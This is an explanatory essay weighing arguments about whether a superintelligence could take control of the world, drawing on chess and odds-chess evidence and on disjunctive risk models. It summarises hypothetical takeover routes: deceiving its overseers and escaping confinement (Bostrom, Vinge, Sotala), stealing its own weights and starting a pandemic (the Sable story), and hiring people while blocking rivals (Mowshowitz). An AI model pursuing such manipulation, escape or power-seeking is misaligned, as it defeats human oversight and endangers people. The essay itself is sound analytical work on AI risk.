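# What a superintelligence could achieve in the world, and whether its methods need to be known

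## What is claimed, and what it assumes

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers expect companies to build one within years or decades, and some of those fear that it would take control of the world from people, or kill them. Newcomers to the subject often ask, reasonably, how a program on a computer could do anything drastic in the world outside it.

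Computers already act on the world through the people who read their screens, the accounts they pay from and the machines they run. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), which condenses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual suggestions for how a superintelligence could do the same. It could get hold of money and pay people, blackmail them with stolen secrets, break into the software that controls critical infrastructure, and eventually operate robots. The dispute is over the book's bolder claim that a sufficiently capable system would reach its goals by one route or another, and that nobody needs to know which to predict the outcome. A route here means a distinct way of reaching a goal, such as persuasion, purchase or physical force.

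The bolder answer doesn't depend on any particular plan, so showing that one plan would fail doesn't refute it. For instance, a critic who shows that a manufactured plague would fail at its third step has refuted only those arguments that relied on that plan. The bolder answer can look evasive, because a claim that survives the failure of every example is hard to test, but it may still be correct.

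Three claims tend to travel together here, and people who argue for one often take themselves to have established the rest:

1. A superintelligence would be extremely capable.
2. Many different routes to its goals would be open to it.
3. One can judge whether it would succeed without knowing which route it would take.

None of these claims implies another. A system that could out-think every physicist alive might run on one sealed machine, with a single operator who reads its answers. It would be very capable, but it could act only through the operator. A system of middling ability could have many routes open to it if a careless company gave it a bank account, a mailing list and the controls of a factory. The claim that one can judge the outcome without knowing the route is also separate. Without examining its plans, one can predict that a computer with no network connection and nobody at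 the screen will achieve nothing, so a prediction that ignores routes can be a prediction of failure. And a brilliant system might have a dozen routes open, while its chance of success on each depended on details such as who watches the accounts or how long a laboratory takes to deliver. In that case, one would have to examine the routes to predict the outcome.

The claim about capability is probably the least contested, partly because it is part of what "superintelligence" means. A sceptic can still doubt that anyone will ever make such a system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least where many AIs work together. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says there is no reason to treat human mental ability as the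 upper limit. But the dispute over routes is about what would follow if superintelligence existed, so a person who thinks it is a century off can take either side.

### Superintelligence, capability and power

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in a review for *Futures*, paraphrases it as a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". This wording does not specify which humans the system is compared with, or how many of them at once.

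Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This excludes AlphaGo, a program that is superhuman at one board game. To show how demanding this standard is, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably outperform these experts, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with unlimited future tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, so no system would ever qualify.

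The definition of superintelligence affects how much remains to be shown about what it could achieve. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes two descriptions from it: a system "smarter than humanity collectively" and one that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". The first is stronger, because a machine could be better than each chemist, lawyer and general and still be no match for all of them together with their laboratories, courts and armies. If a definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains of human activity", and those domains include winning elections and wars, then a superintelligence wins them by definition. It is safer to define superintelligence by cognitive tasks and treat success in the world as something still to be shown.

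This report distinguishes capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, given the tools and access it has. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, position and other people as well as on capability. A junior accountant at a failing firm may understand better than anyone on the board how to save it, and may be able to write the plan, but she cannot sign the cheques or dismiss a director. The firm will still fail unless someone who can do those things listens to her.

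Kraus says in his review that intelligence and power are different things, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case against the doom argument on power in roughly this sense. Even the demanding DeepMind definition does not settle how much power a superintelligence would have. Genewein and colleagues say that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physical law and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit it. They add that much will depend on the interfaces through which AI acts on the world, and on law and regulation, but they leave both out of their forecasts.

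### Where the argument comes from

The expectation is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument is about what the machine could think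 of, and in this passage he says little about what it could do to people, beyond the proviso that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, complained that Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that nobody could confine it. Imagine yourself locked in your house, he wrote, with only limited data access to the outside, and with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Within some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge does not say what the advice would be. The argument is supposed to work without it, which makes this an early case of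 the reasoning now in dispute. (His name also attaches to the principle that in a complex domain a less capable agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more capable one.)

At the story's ratio of a million to one, though, five years for the prisoner is under three minutes for the masters, who could read perhaps a page or two of advice in that time. The prisoner's faster thinking does not make the masters read faster or trust the advice more. The prisoner would have an enormous amount of time to choose the right words, and that might be enough, but the story assumes that it is. Vinge called a mind that is only faster "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind, was the more important case.

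Bostrom made the best-known argument that intelligence leads to power. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), a short answer to a magazine's annual question, says that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since their muscles are not especially strong or their teeth especially sharp. The 2014 book of the same title adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours might come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. This argument rests on one case, and someone who accepts that brains explain human dominance can still ask how much of it was due to language, institutions and the long accumulation of tools. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's list of "superpowers" through which a superintelligence could gain power, which includes hacking and social manipulation.

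Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states the claim about judging outcomes most openly. It separates "hard calls" about how events will unfold from "easy calls" about where they will end up, and it counts human extinction by superintelligence as an easy call. The book also tells a detailed, three-chapter story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Yudkowsky and Soares say their conclusion does not need the story. Kraus criticizes the story anyway, pointing out that many of Sable's successes depend on people being careless about security or ignoring warning signs.

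### The conflict of goals

All of this assumes that the system's goals conflict with ours, meaning that it pursues something people would oppose and continues when they object. Saying that a system "wants" something doesn't imply that it has feelings. A chess program wants to win only in the sense that it does things that help it win, such as protecting its queen. A conflict doesn't require malice either. People clear the forests where orangutans live, as the AI Frontiers summary notes, because they have other uses for the land, and most of them wish the orangutans no harm.

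Whether training would produce such goals is a separate question that depends on different evidence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, separates the premises about goals from the premise that a superintelligence would have the intelligence and physical means to take over whatever it could use on Earth, including people. (That premise already combines capability with power, since physical means depend on what a system can get hold of.) There are two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence does little to determine its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give a system reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources. Someone could reject both theses, expect any superintelligence to be friendly, and still agree that an unfriendly one would win. This section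 therefore assumes a conflict for the sake of argument, since evidence about the available means could not establish that one would occur.

### AI agents at the end of 2026

No existing system is generally recognized as a superintelligence. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own, now finish some work that takes a skilled person most of a day, but they fail at much more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The evaluation nonprofit METR tracks a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Among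 recent models, it has doubled about every four months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially while judgement lags; METR's staff, for example, considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

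How far such figures apply to real work is disputed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the doubling time solid but the horizons much less so, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that agents do far worse on messy research work than the benchmarks suggest. Against that, Genewein and colleagues can point to AI runs that produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside, and Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses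 that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to weigh. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects rapid progress, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but warns against treating that as the baseline.

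## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Stockfish is a chess program that no human player can match. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to defend their view that the result of a conflict with a superintelligence is easy to predict. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book, they say they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves, since that would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but they could easily predict who would win. They expect the same of AIs that act on the world, and think that the smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

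This argument starts from an undisputed fact, unlike a story about a plague or a hacked power station. Yudkowsky had worked out the reasoning in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the former world champion Garry Kasparov instead of Stockfish. Suppose Kasparov plays Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his guesses about moves, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov will probably win. A draw or a loss would count against that prediction.

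In his everyday example, he is in a city he doesn't know and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict each turn, but he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car. He has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey and knows the city, but he doesn't have to know the streets or even where in the city they start.

### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a short proof that a weaker player can't know a stronger one's exact moves in a game too complicated for perfect play. If you knew where Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, would move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Since you don't play that well, you can't know its moves.

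The principle is named after a difficulty the writer Vinge faced. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that he never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The principle fails in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where an ordinary adult already knows the best move. It also assumes that the weaker player has no machine to help. A reader of the Arbital entry points out that one could in theory work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get its exact moves, though not within a lifetime.

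Vinge's principle also applies only to exact moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky says that even he can guess some things about Kasparov's play, such as that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that he won't walk into checkmate on the next move. Experts can guess more. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without any human games. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could usually explain why its chosen move was a reasonable candidate. It won by doing familiar things more consistently. Vinge's principle therefore rules out a complete list of a superintelligence's moves, but a partial list may still be quite useful to a defender.

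### An opponent who moves at random

Unpredictable moves don't by themselves suggest that a player will win. Yudkowsky imagines playing a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. If he gives a queen sacrifice a 2% chance, the computer sacrifices its queen 2% of the time. His forecast of the computer's next move is therefore always the same as his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer.

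When Kasparov makes a move that looked like a blunder, Yudkowsky groans, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed, but he is pleased when the computer that draws its moves at random makes the same move. Arbital explains that Deep Blue plays a move only if it estimates a better chance of winning after that move than after any other, including the one you would have chosen. So when Deep Blue plays a strange move, you learn that the move is probably better than you thought, which you can't learn from a move drawn at random.

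A player who could calculate every line to the end wouldn't face this puzzle, because he would already know what each move was worth. The rest of us can't, so our beliefs about who will win rely on knowledge that our guesses about moves leave out, namely that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought it made something ordinary seem mysterious. One wrote that nobody can predict a pinball's bounces, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that if you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out where the ball would end up, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, as the random opponent shows.

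A third reader's comparison with a thermostat is harder to dismiss. I can't say when my heating will switch on next week, because I don't know the weather, but I can say that the room will be at 20°C. Like the driver, the thermostat responds as its goal requires at the time, though it isn't intelligent. But it also needs a boiler powerful enough to heat the room, and if the boiler is too weak, a better thermostat won't help.

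### How sure a rating lets you be

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, and the confidence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe follows from them by simple arithmetic. Let *d* be the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, and let *E* be the stronger player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have *d* = 0, so *E* is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1 and *E* is 1/1.1, about 0.91. For 800 points, *E* is 1/1.01, about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10:1 at 400 points and 100:1 at 800.

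*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish's rating as about 3700 and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any person has reached, as 2882. The gap of 818 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.991 per game, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point in a hundred games, probably from two draws. The gap is approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. The calculation uses no information about moves, only the two ratings, which summarise the results of many earlier games.

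Stockfish gets this far ahead without playing perfectly. The same post shows a position in which White has extra pieces but can't break through Black's defences (a fortress). A beginner can see that the game is a draw, because Black only has to move his king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as winning until the game nears the limit of fifty moves without progress. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated its position as essentially won and missed a resource that a rival program, Leela, had found, though Stockfish still won the match. AlphaZero lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. The post concludes that an AI could likewise beat us in a struggle for control while failing at some things that people find easy. This seems broadly right. An opponent's blind spot protects you only if you can steer the game towards it, and fortresses are rare.

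### What the forecast needs

For the forecast about Stockfish to be a good one, four things have to be true:

- We know what the player is trying to achieve.
- We have grounds, apart from the result we are predicting, for thinking it is good at this kind of contest.
- It can still win from where it starts.
- Nobody on the other side is as good as it is.

In an ordinary game of chess, the four conditions are so obvious that nobody mentions them: the rules define winning, ratings measure skill, both sides start with the same pieces, and the opponent is human. If any one is missing, the forecast gets worse. For example, Stockfish and AlphaZero are both superhuman, so knowing that each would beat Carlsen isn't enough to predict which would win against the other.

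Chess also lets us test the effect of the starting position separately from skill. For centuries strong players have given weaker ones "odds" by starting without one of their own pieces. By convention a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Odds games therefore show how large a disadvantage a given amount of skill can overcome.

### Games that start a piece down

Some disadvantages are too large for any skill to overcome. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a chess opponent a hundred times smarter than any human, but with only its king and pawns. The essay says that its author, who is out of practice at chess, would easily beat this opponent by trading piece for piece, and that is surely right. Without the pawns, the machine could not win at all, since a lone king cannot give checkmate.

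The essay also claims that small disadvantages are often enough to make a superintelligence lose. It suggests that a thirty-second head start in the strategy game StarCraft would probably let great human players beat a superintelligence consistently, but it reports no test of this.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar claim with numbers. It estimates AlphaZero's Elo rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should drop to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. By the Elo formula, that 1,000-point gap gives the grandmaster an expected score of 0.997.

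Machines have done much better since then. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's ideas, to play without certain pieces, and anyone can play them on Lichess. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who gave the figure of 200 points per pawn, runs these programs on his home computers. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, he estimates that a person needs a rating of about 2350 to break even against the version that starts without its queen, with five minutes for the whole game. That is the level of a strong master, far above 1500. A 2500-rated grandmaster would still come out ahead at that speed, but his expected score would be nearer 0.7 than 0.997, if the Elo formula holds for such lopsided games. Kaufman also reports that Levy Rozman, a popular chess streamer and international master (the title below grandmaster), won one short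 match by only 3 to 2.

With smaller handicaps, Leela beats some of the best players in the world at fast chess. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura. In games of a minute or so, Nakamura managed only a draw against Leela without a queen. In slightly longer games, he lost 14–2 to Leela without a knight and 9½–4½ to Leela without a rook. Another grandmaster, Alexei Sarana, lost 12½–½ to Leela without a knight.

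Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a public contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight, a handicap worth more than a rook but less than a queen. The first strong player to come out ahead over thirty games would win $300. In the first 300 or so games, against international masters and a grandmaster, Leela scored over 86%. The organisers then gave the humans an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong won the prize several days later, scoring 20–14 after losing on his first day.

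But fast games favour the machine. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, a reader objected that such games prove little, because people blunder when they have no time to think. The organisers replied that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to catch in long games. They also estimated that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour, so the results are still some evidence about slower chess.

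At slower speeds the results are mixed. Playing without a knight, Leela won fourteen of eighteen games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and drew two, with fifteen minutes plus ten seconds a move for each side, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, Leela had the same handicap. Liang lost six of the ten three-minute games and won none, but he won one of the match's other four games and lost none, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Joel Benjamin, also a grandmaster, then beat Leela in a match at full tournament speed, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* calls the match close.

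The most careful test took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a club event with prize money, precautions against cheating and ninety minutes per player. Playing without a rook, Leela won eighteen games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97%, and some people who scored above 90% lost.

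The organisers' estimates from all this can be put side by side. Each is roughly the rating a person would need to break even.

| Leela starts without | Each player's time | Rating needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | 2550 | Kaufman |
| Queen | 5 minutes | 2350 | Kaufman |
| Queen (opponent gives up a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2600 | Leela Chess Zero |
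| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2900 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2400 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2600 | Leela Chess Zero |

More time to think greatly helps the weaker side. At rook odds, it lowers the rating a human needs to break even by about 500 points, from above the human record to the level of an international master. Leela played quickly in Jerusalem even though the games were long, so the slower pace mainly helped the humans. At full tournament speed, the very best players should still win with an extra knight. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem event, expected this too, but noted that the Leela team thinks Leela will one day beat them even when it starts without a rook.

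The online figures probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs results by handicap and rating, suggests that people who start winning regularly stop playing or choose a harder setting, while those who lose keep playing. People also tend to copy Leela's speed, and so play worse than they could. Neither problem is likely to explain Nakamura's 14–2 loss.

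Leela's success at odds also depended on special training. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the first version to play without its queen performed at only about 1800 on Lichess's scale for slower games. A later survey by Kaufman estimated that Leela, playing White, would break even in three-minute games against opponents rated 2767. The two scales differ, but most of that gap is probably real improvement. Against a perfect opponent, a player who is a queen down has no good moves, so Leela has to play for human mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random protects you from being outguessed, but you have to exploit a predictable opponent's habits to beat them. Leela keeps the position complicated, avoids trades and waits for an error.

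So strength from an equal start didn't automatically carry over to playing from behind. Leela learned to play from behind through training games in which losing did it no harm. A superintelligence trying to get free of its owners might have no such practice, since it might not get a second attempt if the first failed. We can't tell from chess whether it would need the practice. It might understand people well enough to do without it, as a good negotiator can do well in a country she has never visited.

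### From the board to the world

Chess results refute the common intuition that a large material advantage makes a contest safe for the less intelligent side. Most people would have expected an extra queen to be enough for a master. But these results don't tell us how large an advantage people would need against a superintelligence. In chess, we can say roughly how many rating points a knight is worth at a given speed, but outside chess nobody can say how much intelligence makes up for a lack of other resources, such as money, legal standing or control over one's own off switch.

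We also don't know what the starting position would be. Yudkowsky didn't need to know where in the city his friend's journey started, because every part of a city has a road to the airport. A system on a sealed machine may have no way to reach its goal, while one that already runs a company's accounts and servers starts in a strong position. People can also improve a system's position over time. One reader of the Intrinsic Perspective essay thought it more likely that humanity would hand over decisions to AI because its advice was so good, and then find itself in the no-win position.

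Unlike chess, the world also has no fixed list of legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI acting in the world might overcome its starting disadvantages in ways nobody had considered. The people opposing it also have options that a chess player lacks, such as unplugging it, calling the police or taking another month to think. The odds games suggest that the extra month could be valuable.

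People disagree about whether this openness favours the smarter side. A commenter on *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests comparing games by how many strategies they allow. Perfect skill gives no advantage over a competent adult at noughts and crosses, but it gives a large one at chess and, the commenter suggests, a larger one at Go, so it should give a still larger one in the world. The Intrinsic Perspective essay argues that as games get more complex, prediction gets harder, and numbers and resources count for more. Both extrapolate from a few games to the world, which is very different. The commenter has examples of superhuman play to compare, while the StarCraft case is a guess. But in all the games on the commenter's list, both players can see the whole board, whereas people in the real world can hide things from an AI.

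Assuming a conflict specifies the system's goal less fully than the rules of chess specify a player's. We know that the system wants something people would try to prevent, but not how it would weigh a risky attempt to get everything it wants against safely getting half. This matters even in chess. The Jerusalem report explains that Leela's settings treat its opponents as strong enough to score 50% at the handicap, so it often accepts an early draw by repetition against weaker players whom it might well have beaten. A superintelligence that could win might also prefer to settle if fighting carried some chance of losing everything.

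A superintelligence by definition outclasses any person, so the condition that nobody on the other side is as good looks the easiest to meet. But people could oppose it together and with AIs of their own. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that if all the world's grandmasters played AlphaZero together, conferring over one move a day, AlphaZero would win a hundred games before they won one. Nobody has tested this. If the prediction is right, adding more weak players doesn't produce a strong one at chess. Wars and markets are different because a thousand people can do a thousand things at once instead of choosing a single move together.

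### Is success part of the definition?

The remaining condition is that we have independent grounds for thinking the system is capable. Here a critic can object that the argument is circular because it builds success into the meaning of "superintelligence". Some of the wording leaves it open to this objection. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a kind of "optimization process", something that steers the future towards a target. If we measure how smart a system is by how well it steers, then smarter systems are by definition better at reaching their targets.

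But we can measure capability before the contest we want to predict. Kasparov's rating came from earlier games, and he could still lose the next one. Yudkowsky likewise says that his belief in Kasparov's skill amounts to a prediction. A lost game would count against it, so it can't be true by definition.

One reader of the essay asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, since those words also describe how well someone can get what they want. Another answered that intelligence lies inside the agent and wealth outside it, so changing only the agent's surroundings can change its wealth but not its intelligence. Odds chess comes close to testing this. The Leela team uses the same trained network for knight odds and rook odds, so its skill doesn't change. But at tournament speed, the rating a person needs to break even against it is about 2600 with knight odds and about 2400 with rook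 odds. So in chess, at least, capability and success are distinct, and we can measure both.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the believer still has more to prove. Elo ratings predict chess results well because they are calculated from past chess results. For a superintelligence, the evidence beforehand would come from mathematical proofs, scientific work and software tasks like those METR uses, while the prediction would be about who controls the world. Nobody has a record of contests for that kind of control involving an AI. Bostrom argues, by comparing humans with gorillas, that skill at such tasks would carry over to gaining control, but the Stockfish example doesn't show that it would.

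A prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game is wrong if he loses. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence would get its way should likewise be able to say in advance how it would have to score on cognitive tests, what access it would start with, and what failure would show that the prediction was wrong. If they would respond to every possible failure by saying that the system can't have been a real superintelligence, their prediction is true by definition.

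## Many routes to the same end

The chess argument predicts the winner from skill alone. Another argument for the same forecast relies on the number of ways a superintelligence could win. If it could gain control by persuasion, purchase, hacking or force, people who blocked one of these would still face the other three. Writers on the subject call this the disjunctive argument, because a claim of the form "A or B or C" is a disjunction.

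*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models the risk from power-seeking AI as a conjunction, while Soares models AI catastrophe as a disjunction.

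### The routes people have listed

Bostrom's 2014 book has the best-known list. *Superintelligence 8* gives his six "superpowers" and what each would be for:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and getting out of human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
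- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. A system that hacked better than any living person wouldn't qualify, but one that hacked better than all the world's security agencies and software companies combined would.

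These six skills can be parts of one route rather than six separate routes. Bostrom's sketch of a takeover uses most of them: the system improves itself, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, escapes if it needs to, and finally acts in the open. Bostrom also suggests that a system with a few of these skills could develop others, for instance by using its skill at AI research to build social skills. The skills would therefore tend to appear together, and a system that was poor at the first skill might lack several others.

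In *No Physical Substrate, No Problem* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that a program without a body could still do a lot of harm by paying or persuading people to act for it. Generals, similarly, are dangerous even though they rarely fire guns themselves. Skills such as manipulation and earning money would therefore let the program affect the physical world.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) answers a more specific criticism, that takeover stories require every event in a chain to happen: the AI escapes, becomes powerful, and does so too fast for anyone to react. Sotala replies that most of these steps have substitutes. For example, the AI might escape by tricking a guard or finding a security flaw, but its owners might also release it deliberately because their competitors were already letting AIs run their firms. He points out that traders trust algorithms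 with enormous sums even though Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million through a software glitch in 2012. Others might release an AI because they thought confining it was cruel, were convinced it was safe, or were dying and hoped it could save them.

The AI might even be in control while still confined. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes a hypothetical AI corporate adviser whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

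Sotala also suggests that an AI might not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulation. He describes how power could shift gradually too, as firms and governments give AIs one task after another to save money, until the AIs run large parts of society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops a related idea, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds.

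In the scenarios Sotala calls disjunctive, the AI still needs both a source of capability and a way of getting free to use it. There are many options for each. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* says that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

### A dull plan and a dramatic one

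Mowshowitz chose one unimaginative plan, rather than collecting routes, and removed everything that a sceptic might call magic. His superintelligence can't redesign itself, invent fundamentally new technology or control minds. It is smarter and much faster than people, can copy itself, is loose on the internet, and wants everyone dead. It gets money, uses it to get people to do things, prevents anyone from creating a rival superintelligence, and keeps accumulating power. If people notice, they don't shut down the internet to stop it. Eventually the people working for it take control, it automates the infrastructure it depends on, and it kills everyone.

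Mowshowitz meant this as a minimum. If the dull plan would work, a system with better ideas should do at least as well. He polled his Twitter followers on the steps and was surprised by how many doubted the plan. The step about preventing rivals divided them most evenly, with 43.7% thinking it would work and 48.6% thinking it wouldn't. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% didn't. Polling one writer's followers helps show which steps people doubt, but not whether the plan would work.

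Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable is much more dramatic. Sable's stolen copy takes cryptocurrency and uses it to rent computers. It then releases a virus that seems to cause a mild cold but gives people cancer a month later. People desperate for treatments give Sable huge amounts of computing power and put AIs into the jobs the sick have left. Sable becomes intelligent enough to do without people only later.

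80,000 Hours retold the story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a video, and its *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* says that the retelling differs from the book in several ways. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example, not a forecast, so the changes don't matter as long as some story of this kind could happen.

### Why a story can fail and the claim survive

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability but never raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule, which *burdensome details* states as "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. For example, rain tomorrow is more probable than rain tomorrow and a late 8.15 train. Psychologists have found that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, because it sounds more realistic. They call this the conjunction fallacy.

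If a takeover story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 12%. For the same reason, the story of Sable is unlikely to happen exactly as told.

The claim that a superintelligence would succeed somehow leaves the details open, so its probability is the total across every way it could succeed, including ways nobody has thought of. The claim is therefore at least as probable as any one story of success, and it can still be true if Sable's virus wouldn't work.

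Having many routes doesn't by itself make the total probability large. A thousand separate stories with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each add up to only 1%. It also matters which step a critic attacks. Kraus's complaint about careless security would matter little if only Sable's route relied on carelessness, because the believer could give up that route. But if theft, fraud and sabotage all rely on it, the complaint weakens all of them.

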